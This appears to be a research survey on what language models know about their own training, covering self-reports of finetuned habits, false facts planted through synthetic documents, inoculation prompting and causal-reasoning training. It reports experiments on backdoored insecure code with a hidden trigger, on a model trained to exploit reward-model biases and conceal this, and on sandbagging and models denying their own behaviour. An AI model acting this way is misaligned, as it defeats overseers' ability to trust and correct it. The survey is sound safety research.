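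These tests measured purchase decisions rather than negative control outcomes, so they don't show whether a statement about random assignment would stop user drift. Such a statement might work less well in a long conversation. If the simulated man tells the technical coach that he is training for a marathon, the model will probably keep playing a runner, much as a model in the prize-or-frog problem treats its own choice as evidence. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* tested a different instruction, which limited where a persona trait should apply. Over ten turns, that instruction reduced unwanted shifts in all eight models, but only three met the study's standard throughout.

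Another limit, mentioned in an earlier abstract of *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, is that the estimated effect depends on the particular experiment described. That effect may not be the one a shop needs to know if it wants to raise its prices permanently.

### Do models know the population?

The comparison with an observational study assumes that the model at least reproduces the patterns found among real people. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested this with ten sources of American statistics on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. One question is whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.03, its implied rate is 0.01/0.04 = 25%, which the paper compares with the rate in a national survey.

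A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the real distribution. A score of 0 means they are no better than treating every answer as equally likely or, for some yes-or-no questions, always giving the more common answer. The table shows the average scores of the best open-weight models.

| How the researchers obtained the rates | One characteristic given | Two to five given |
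|---|---|---|
| From the probabilities of the possible answers | 22 | 17 |
| By asking the model for a percentage | 41 | 33 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of the harder questions. But no model did appreciably better than a rule that assigned everyone the population's overall rate, regardless of age or sex, which scored 46. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 questions where it had scored zero.

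Plečko and colleagues connect this to the causal hierarchy. Even with the right causal assumptions, a model that has the wrong observational distribution isn't guaranteed to answer questions about interventions correctly. It could still get an effect right because it has read about a similar experiment, or because its errors cancel between conditions. The models are also more than a year old and mostly small. Still, a simulation that starts from a person's age and sex depends on knowing how groups differ, and these models did poorly at that. An analyst who removes all the drift from such a simulation may still get an estimate for a population that doesn't match any real one.

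Realistic answers don't guarantee realistic effects either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their errors in the treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers was almost unrelated to accuracy in estimating effects.

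A newer model with much fuller personas had a different problem, which was understating how much a treatment changed people's beliefs. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each real respondent's answers from before the treatment, partly to keep the person the same in both conditions. The treatment told people how many others supported action on climate change. It shifted the simulated respondents' beliefs about social norms by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people. Sonnet did reproduce the treatment's larger effect on people who had underestimated that support. It also matched the human effect on intentions, within a set margin, in three of four tests, but predicting no effect would have passed all four.

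## What models can report about their own training

A language model's training data contains many policy-generated correlations. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) lists several. Filters against toxic text may remove a disproportionate amount of text written in dialect. Deleting duplicates changes how often a fact appears. Human raters tend to prefer longer responses, so a model that learns from their choices may write long responses whether or not the length helps the user.

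Logs from an earlier system can mislead in the same way as hospital records. In an invented log, a company's routing rule sends 900 hard queries and 100 easy ones to a large model, and 100 hard queries and 900 easy ones to a small model. The large model gets 70% of its hard queries and 95% of its easy ones right, compared with 50% and 90% for the small model. Overall, though, the large model scores 72.5% and the small one 86%. A new router that learned from these totals would send everything to the small model and get 70% of the same queries right, compared with 82.5% if it sent everything to the large model.

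Developers also write or select text to produce a particular behavior. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the source of small open models' denials that they are conscious. The standard wording was almost absent from the trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the first stage of training but common in the much smaller set of sample dialogues that developers had chosen for finetuning. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of an inner state only if that state helped cause it, so neither a trained denial nor a trained claim of consciousness is evidence about whether a model is conscious.

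The model from the first section, whose finetuning examples praised every business plan, could report on that pattern in several ways.

| What the model reports | Example |
|---|---|
| A habit | "I praise most business plans." |
| Training as the cause of the habit | "I do this because I was trained to." |
| An arranged pattern in the data | "My examples contain only praise because someone chose them that way." |

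A model that reports only its habit of praising plans may still treat that praise as good judgment. Knowing that training caused the habit doesn't show whether the praise is accurate, since training also causes a model's correct answers. Only the report about the data gives a reason to think that the praise has little to do with the quality of the plans.

### Describing a habit

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues finetuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it to them. One model learned to make risky choices. When the researchers asked how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey argues that the model must have used privileged access to its internals.

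Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to take risks, one to write insecure code, and one to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word. Then they asked questions such as whether the model wrote secure or insecure code. The answers matched the training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for code, and 68% to 72% for the game, depending on the secret word.

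Bozoukov and colleagues found that very small changes to the network were enough. Adding a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations produced about the same rates. When they applied the vector for risk to questions about code, or the vector for code to questions about risk, the model gave the matching answer only 10% to 22% of the time, so the vectors did not simply make it agree that it had some unusual habit.

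The result still has a less impressive explanation. A vector that pushes a model toward risk may make it favor the word "risk" in any context, including when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety. The model would then answer "risk" because of this tendency, without having observed the tendency in itself.

In a study that Lindsey also summarizes, Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then state the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This result is harder to explain by general knowledge about AI, which would not have helped because the weights were random.

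### Answers that would fit any model

Two studies from September 2026 are less encouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's description of itself predicts its behavior better than a description of AI in general does. They used nine tests of behaviors such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and gaming a task's scoring. The tests covered six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

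One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects. The model then predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 means they don't follow them at all. The researchers also asked the model to make the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

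| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in predicting its behavior. Even when the models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' self-reports predicted a model's behavior better (0.35) than its own self-report did. Showing a model its record on other parts of the test raised its score to 0.19, but a separate model that read the same record scored 0.28.

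Part of the problem was that models denied their own behavior. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every subject, and a prediction that is the same for every subject scores zero. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model's claim that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

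On some tests, a model had little to report that was specific to it. For example, roughly the same academic subjects were hard for all the models, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in those scores was specific to the model. On tests of whether agents violate policies, as much as 97% was, but the self-descriptions did no better. The leading models did not do detectably better than the small ones, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

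Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior in the records, but the finetuning changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Following a rule without naming it

In the other study, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. The other learned through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more of the five ingredients it left out. Neither version's training prompts mentioned a rule. The table shows results for 100 new dishes.

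| Measure | Untrained | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ingredient list contains none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Average number of the five it says it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when told that it was trained to avoid some ingredients | 65% | 19% | 19% |
| Names at least one that a professional chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

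Training made the model follow the rule and also made it less likely to name the ingredients. Given a prompt with the false claim that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, the untrained model named at least one of the five in 65% of its replies, presumably by guessing common ones. After training, that share fell to 19%. The drop can't be a loss of knowledge about the rule, because the untrained model had no rule to report.

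The last row shows that the trained models also stopped naming these ingredients when describing what a chef would use. They seem to have learned to avoid the words in any context, which would make it hard for them to say that they avoid garlic, for example. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed the banned ingredients did not help, but these made up only about 2% of the training data.

Agarwal concludes that the model had not lost access to the rule, because its answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Predicting from each ingredient's average rate would have given 77.4%. However, only 19% of the recipes in that comparison left out garlic. A model that omits all five ingredients from about nine recipes in ten could not have produced those recipes, so the 87.8% may not describe the trained model.

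### Why the results differ

The successful experiments asked easier questions. Bozoukov and colleagues named a topic, such as lotteries, and asked the model for its overall tendency, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model would do something more often. A model might know that it gives in easily without knowing that it does so more in law than in physics.

Models do much worse when the question doesn't name the topic. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave models habits such as mentioning tidal pools or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then asked the models open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Without help, Qwen3 models of three sizes described the habit less than 10% of the time.

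The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on many models with known habits. When they attached it to models with other habits, the reporting rate rose to 38% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77% for the largest. This suggests that the models' weights contain information about their habits that the models don't normally use in their answers. The adapter also produces false reports. With it attached, two models that deliberately underperform reported doing so in 33% of responses, but models with other problems also reported deliberate underperformance in 16% of responses.

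Whether a model can report a habit also depends on how it acquired the habit. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes evidence that narrow finetuning often acts like a constant steering vector. Such a vector is present whatever the prompt, so it can affect the model's answers about itself as well as its choices between lotteries. The effect weakens when the habit appears only after a trigger. Blandfort and Pawar studied ordinary habits that come from the whole of training, and they point out that nothing in that training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

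This doesn't explain the recipe experiment, where the finetuning was also narrow but the direction of the training probably made the difference. Training on risky choices makes a model more likely to say "risky", while training against garlic makes it less likely to say "garlic". A finetuned model's self-description may therefore be right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues' results with random weights suggest that this does not fully explain models' self-descriptions, at least for the larger GPT-4o models.

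### Naming training as the cause

Few of these experiments test whether a model can identify training as the cause of a habit. In some of their prompts, Bozoukov and colleagues and Agarwal tell the model that someone trained it to behave in a certain way, and the model only has to fill in the behavior. Any model can also report that training shaped it, because this is widely known to be true of every model. A more informative report would identify what a particular round of training added.

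In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this for facts instead of habits. They invented 24 false facts of varying plausibility and had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents for each, such as news articles and textbook passages that treated the fact as true. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for one fact at a time, mixed with ordinary web text.

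| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

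The researchers then told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. A model that could tell which of its beliefs came from the new documents should have dropped the false one, but the warning lowered belief only slightly. Models also kept believing most of the false facts after four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Belief in the obvious errors was the least stable. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

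More reasoning didn't help. In a test with six of the facts, Qwen3-32B changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences inside the network. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the planted facts as true and the corresponding real facts as false, except for the most obvious errors. In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any consistent difference between the two groups. The classifier identified most of the false facts but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

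A difference in activations doesn't show that the model disbelieves a fact. The planted documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the classifier seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement looked. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In finetuned versions of Qwen3-8B, these words appeared for false facts the model had not learned in finetuning, but not for the one it had.

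Slocum and colleagues also asked models directly what false information their finetuning had contained. With a basic version of the method, models sometimes named the right topic. They did this about as often when the researchers described the information as true instead of false, so the models were probably bringing up whatever was most prominent after finetuning. Adding ordinary web text to the finetuning data and a special marker to the start of each planted document almost eliminated these answers.

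One model studied by Shenoy and colleagues provides a closer test of whether models can name the cause of a habit. Researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that predicts which answers raters will prefer, and to conceal this. It had learned 52 habits that the reward model supposedly scored highly. It disclosed two of them without help and 16 with the adapter. It never mentioned trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the reason for all 52. This doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, because its training had discouraged disclosure and the adapter had learned to report only one habit per model.

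### Noticing interference during a conversation

Models can sometimes notice an intervention that happens while they are running. Lindsey introduced an experiment in which researchers add a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model, "Do you detect an injected thought?" *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats this with 500 concepts on open models.

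In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They then inserted text into the model's earlier replies that argued for the other choice in the model's voice, and asked the model whether it had written all of its side of the conversation.

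| Model | Interference | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, in Lindsey's experiment | Altered activations | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Altered activations | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with its tendency to refuse removed | Altered activations | 64% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before post-training | Altered activations | About 40% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Inserted text | 9–35% | 0% |

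Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a change in its activations about 40% of the time, whether or not anyone had altered them. OLMo, another open model, could tell altered activations from unaltered ones only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finetuning on good answers alone did not produce this ability. The rise in the detection rate to 64% suggests that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses some correct reports.

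Models may also react to inserted text without identifying it. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference but still said it had written the inserted passage. In transcripts of programming work, the results depended heavily on other cues. Some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own, and Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, so it would catch nearly all the inserted text even though it couldn't tell that text from its own.

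These interventions are easier for a model to detect than a change in training. When someone inserts a reply in favor of blockbuster games, the model still has its old preference to compare it with. Finetuning can change the preference itself, so the model no longer has the old one for comparison.

### Recognizing an arranged pattern

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a model can recognize that a pattern in its training data exists because someone arranged it. One possible test would train two models on separate datasets that contain the same pattern and ask each model where the pattern came from. A selection rule would have created the pattern in only one of the datasets. The rule would have to leave some trace, such as a gap or a label, because no model could distinguish identical datasets. The test would also need to compare the answers with those of other models,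 because a model can say that raters favor long answers simply from having read about it.

The closest result comes from a variation in which Slocum and colleagues labeled every planted document as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version of the label also listed the false claims. Both labels weakened belief in the obvious errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized that they were false. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also found that finetuning on documents that flag a claim as false makes models believe the claim.

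Giving models general knowledge of the method did not help either. Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about planting facts with synthetic documents, and then used that method to plant facts in it. The method worked as well as before. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) likewise reports that obviously synthetic data still influences models significantly. It adds that even a model that recognizes the method might act on the data, because doing so is the best way to imitate other models trained on such data.

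One reason may be that finetuning on documents rewards a model for predicting the text, and learning the false fact helps with this whether or not the fact is labeled as false. The label made a difference mainly when it changed the model's task. When the training examples were conversations with an instruction to pretend that the fact was true, the model did not treat it as true once the instruction was removed. Inoculation prompting, which puts the reason for an unwanted behavior into the training examples, relies on a similar effect.

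These experiments measure whether the model came to believe the fact, not whether a model trained on labeled documents could later say that someone had planted its belief. Another result suggests such a report would be difficult. Before finetuning, Llama 3.3 70B rated most of the planted documents as obviously machine-written. After finetuning, it rated the documents about its own planted fact as more realistic than before and, for some of the plausible facts, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

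## Training examples that state why a behaviour appears

Labels saying that a document was planted did little to stop models from believing it, but inoculation prompting, which also adds text to the training data, has a much larger effect. Trainers pair examples of an unwanted behavior with an instruction that asks for it, such as "You always speak in Spanish" before answers in Spanish. When they remove the instruction after training, the model shows less of the behavior than if it had learned from the examples alone. The method is useful when the examples also teach something valuable and are worth keeping.

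Researchers disagree about why these training examples work. The instruction may account for the behaviour, so that training changes the model's general habits less. Or the model may learn the behaviour anyway and tie it to the instruction, which then acts as a trigger.

### Explaining away

Suppose 10 of 100 students favor a tax on bicycles, and all 10 write essays defending it. A teacher also picks 20 of the 100 by lottery and tells them to defend the tax. Two of these 20 already favor it, so 28 students write essays, and 10 of them (36%) believe what they wrote.

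Anyone who reads one of these essays should raise the probability that its writer favors the tax from 10% to 36%. A reader who then learns that the teacher assigned the essay should go back to 10%, because only 2 of the 20 assigned students favor the tax. When either of two causes could have produced an observation, learning that one was present weakens the evidence for the other, an effect called explaining away.

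In inoculation prompting, the instruction corresponds to the teacher's assignment, and the model's general tendencies correspond to the student's opinions. The analogy is loose, since training doesn't calculate the probabilities of causes. It adjusts the model to make the example responses more likely, and the adjustments are generally smaller when the instruction already makes those responses likely.

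### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Two teams published the method in October 2025 under the same title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before each training example, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

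They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Their examples contained insecure code, answers that gamed a grading rule, or just odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced general misbehavior in all three cases, although the model still wrote insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three other models.

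The content of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the assistant's code often has "a subtle error of some sort" worked, but a placebo with almost the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other behaviors on small open models.

| Training examples | An instruction they used | Result once they removed it | Unrelated control |
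|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | Less cheating, more correct programs | "Do not write any code in C#" |
| Restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" always goes with a high rating | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | Most of the lost accuracy restored, with the best instruction | The same claim about shoe size |
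| Math replies that praise a user who is always right | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | Less agreement with wrong answers | "Answer in English" |
| Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | Less toxic, slightly more persuasive | A request to reply in English |

The unrelated instructions did much worse than the best relevant ones. In the coding test, every training example contained cheating, yet with two of the four relevant instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. In the math test, instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. An instruction can therefore affect one part of a behavior without affecting a closely related part.

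The researchers created a correlation in the restaurant reviews by keeping only favorable reviews that mentioned ambiance and unfavorable ones that didn't. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. The instruction described the pattern but didn't mention the selection rule. Even so, it worked better than telling the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance.

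### What is left to learn

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive the effect in a few steps. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the untrained model gives response y to prompt x, and let q(y | x) be the frequency of that response in the training examples. Training on the examples acts like a reward for responses that are more common there than in the model's own output:

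reward without the instruction = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its original behavior. (The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every response.) Adding an instruction s leaves the examples unchanged but changes the model's starting probability:

reward with the instruction = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, s)]

The second reward equals the first minus

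β log [π₀(y | x, s) / π₀(y | x)],

which measures how much the instruction alone raises the probability of the response.

Suppose 80% of the training examples flatter the user, and the model does so 10% of the time before training. Training has to double that rate three times to match the examples. If an instruction to flatter raises the rate to 40%, training only has to double it once. If the instruction raises it to 80%, training doesn't have to change it, and if the instruction raises it to 90%, training will lower it.

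This calculation covers only the model's behavior while the instruction is present. What carries over once it is gone is a separate question, and Wichers and colleagues propose a simple formula for it:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the examples − level the instruction already produces)

If k is 1, everything the model learns under the instruction carries over, and if k is 0, nothing does. Suppose flattery and clear writing both start at 10 on a 100-point scale, the examples score 80 on both, and the instruction raises flattery to 60 but leaves clarity at 10. If k is 1, the trained model scores 30 for flattery and 80 for clarity, while if k is 0, it scores 10 on both. The behavior that the trainers want to keep is therefore a good test of the two accounts, because a model that ties everything it learns to the instruction will lose that behavior too.

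In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait, k was consistently close to 1. When the examples were playful and brief and the instruction was to be brief, the model still learned almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When the examples were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the instruction had already made empathy likely.

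The derivation also implies that the more an instruction draws out the behavior before training, the more it should suppress the behavior afterward. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that such instructions often fail to produce the behavior in an untrained model.

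These exceptions are less damaging than they look, because the formula depends on ratios of probabilities. An instruction that makes a response a thousand times more likely, from one in a million to one in a thousand, removes ten doublings, but a test with a hundred samples would probably still never show the response. Slocum and colleagues' planted documents are a harder case. Labels listing the false claims in advance should have made those claims likely in the text that followed, yet belief in the plausible ones hardly weakened, and the derivation alone doesn't explain why.

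### A trigger instead of an explanation

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the effect doesn't depend on the instruction's meaning. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may learn to behave as in the examples only when it sees that sentence. They tested this with irrelevant sentences, such as one stating that Venus spins clockwise. In five of seven setups, at least some irrelevant sentences suppressed some of the trained behaviors. Fixed inoculation instructions often suppressed wanted behaviors as well, as the formula predicts for a small k.

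Riché and Warncke then replaced the single instruction with many rephrasings, up to several thousand. Every rephrasing gives the same cause, so explaining away should still work, while a trigger that depends on exact wording should weaken. In one setup, the wanted behavior returned and the unwanted one rose only slightly. But with insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. They conclude that both mechanisms operate, in proportions that depend heavily on the setup, and that when the method works well, the effect is mainly genuine inoculation. They used small models and one training run per condition, and they acknowledge that rephrasing might also hinder genuine inoculation.

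Prompts can also bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not have this effect on the original model.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time on questions in the same format as the 90. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. In the nine models where inoculation had worked, the rate was close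 to 100% with the instruction and also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

A relapse under the original instruction is weak evidence for a trigger, because an untrained model may also obey a request to be evil. Relapses under harmless or opposite prompts are stronger evidence because those prompts contain no request for the behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a related case in which a model scored 90.6 out of 100 for writing in capitals under the exact training instruction, but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals.

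Other results are hard to explain by a trigger alone. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some protection remains even when the instruction is present at test time. If the instruction were only a trigger, it should bring the behavior back in full. Tan and colleagues taught a small model to answer in German when prompted with "You are Alice" and in Spanish when prompted with "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers that all began with "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made it answer in German as Bob too, so the protection depended on what the model had already learned about Alice.

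The two accounts are compatible, because an instruction can reduce how much a model has to learn, and the model can associate what it does learn with the instruction's wording. Dubiński and colleagues' comparison of training data fits this view. They trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that either GPT-4.1 or another model had written under the inoculation instruction. GPT-4.1 should have less to learn from its own answers, because the instruction had already led it to write them. When the researchers restored the instruction, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's.

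Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, deliberately use the trigger. They replace the English instruction with a new token and remove that token before release, so that users can't easily bring the behavior back. They conclude that their method hides the behavior behind inputs that nobody can reach, rather than deleting it. A hidden behavior may still appear, though. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), English synonyms for a similar token, and even prompts that negated it, often brought out misaligned answers.

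### Side effects

Inoculation can make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behavior, and one of the two also became more likely to follow harmful instructions in general. Training on the Reddit replies with inoculation reduced the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions, even when the replies were not toxic. In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection from inoculation.

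Small changes in wording can also greatly weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Agreeing less doesn't necessarily make a model more helpful. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a similar math test, redesigned to prevent shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

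Inoculation has weaker results on realistic data than on purpose-built examples. When Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of a large training set to add traits such as frequent mentions of goblins, inoculation substantially reduced those traits. The original data already taught models to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation did not consistently reduce that behavior, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Their derivation assumes that the unwanted behavior is statistically independent of other behaviors, which is often false in ordinary data.

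### Who supplies the cause

In all these experiments, the trainers supplied the reason the examples were unusual, so the model did not have to infer it. A lower rate of bad behaviour doesn't show that the model could report that reason if asked about its training.

The stated cause doesn't have to be true. The "malicious, evil" instruction worked for the examples about liking recorder solos, even though liking them isn't malicious. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal from about 10% to 25%. Instructions to love owls and to hate owls both prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. Mentioning owls seems to have mattered more than giving the right reason. By contrast, the explanations that helped agents learn from ambiguous records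 were useful because they were correct.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, in which the user's request contained a special sequence of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the sequence. The model misbehaved when a request contained the sequence. The researchers then added an instruction to all the training examples, saying that the assistant was malicious only when the request contained "an unusual token". The instruction didn't identify the sequence or say which examples were bad, but it largely stopped the sequence from causing misbehavior. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. The model apparently connected the vague description with the right feature of its data, but the researchers had to suspect a trigger before they could write the instruction.

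## Training models to tell observation from intervention

If a model could work out why its data look unusual, trainers would not need to tell it the reason. Several teams have tried to train models in causal reasoning. Most of them describe the causal structure in the prompt and reward the model for calculating the right answer. This can raise scores a great deal, but the model may still overlook a causal structure that the prompt doesn't describe.

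### Learning to calculate effects

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on a dataset called CauGym. It contains seven kinds of question, such as how large a treatment's average effect is or how much of the effect passes through a mediator. A program draws a random graph of ten yes-or-no variables and gives them sensible names, sensible names with scrambled relationships, or four-letter nonsense names. Each question lists the graph's arrows and the necessary probabilities, and names the quantity to calculate. The answer must be a number to four decimal places, usually with a yes or no.

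The researchers briefly finetuned on worked solutions, then compared three ways to continue training. Supervised finetuning used 3,500 more worked solutions. Offline reinforcement learning used a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. In online reinforcement learning, the model generated its own solutions and received a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. The table shows accuracy on six of the nine test sets. Each reinforcement learning result is an average over two algorithms.

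| Test set | After the first round | Supervised finetuning | Offline reinforcement learning | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 51% | 70% | 55% | 93% |
| Reworded | 47% | 62% | 49% | 86% |
| Quantity not named | 34% | 40% | 31% | 90% |
| Confounder to adjust for | 39% | 54% | 39% | 84% |
| Irrelevant probabilities added | 50% | 66% | 50% | 90% |
| Necessary probabilities removed | 52% | 54% | 56% | 82% |

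Average scores on the other three test sets, which contain ordinary mathematics, changed by less than two points. The best algorithm, GRPO, compares several of the model's answers to the same question. It raised the model's score on the standard questions from 27.2% before any training to 93.5%. OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 55.4%.

These gaps probably exaggerate the improvement in causal reasoning. In a sample question from the paper, "appearance" has a 43.6% chance of being high when traffic congestion is low and a 5.1% chance when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made high "appearance" more likely. The correct answer is "no", but the answer key has "yes". In the reworded version, the question is whether the probability would be *reduced*, which makes "yes" correct. If many questions have this fault, a model that reasons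 correctly loses marks, and a model trained on them learns the key's convention. This would help explain why the large DeepSeek-R1 model, which had no CauGym training, scored 57% on the standard questions and 65% on the reworded ones.

When the question did not name the quantity, about 68% of the starting model's answers failed because the model repeated itself, gave irrelevant explanations or behaved oddly in some other way. No answers failed for these reasons after GRPO, which partly explains the rise from 34% to 90%.

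None of the tests requires a model to notice an unstated structure. Even prompts that omit the name of the quantity include the arrows and probabilities. The test with missing probabilities comes closer, but its prompt tells the model what to write if the information is insufficient. Every problem in that set is incomplete, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%.

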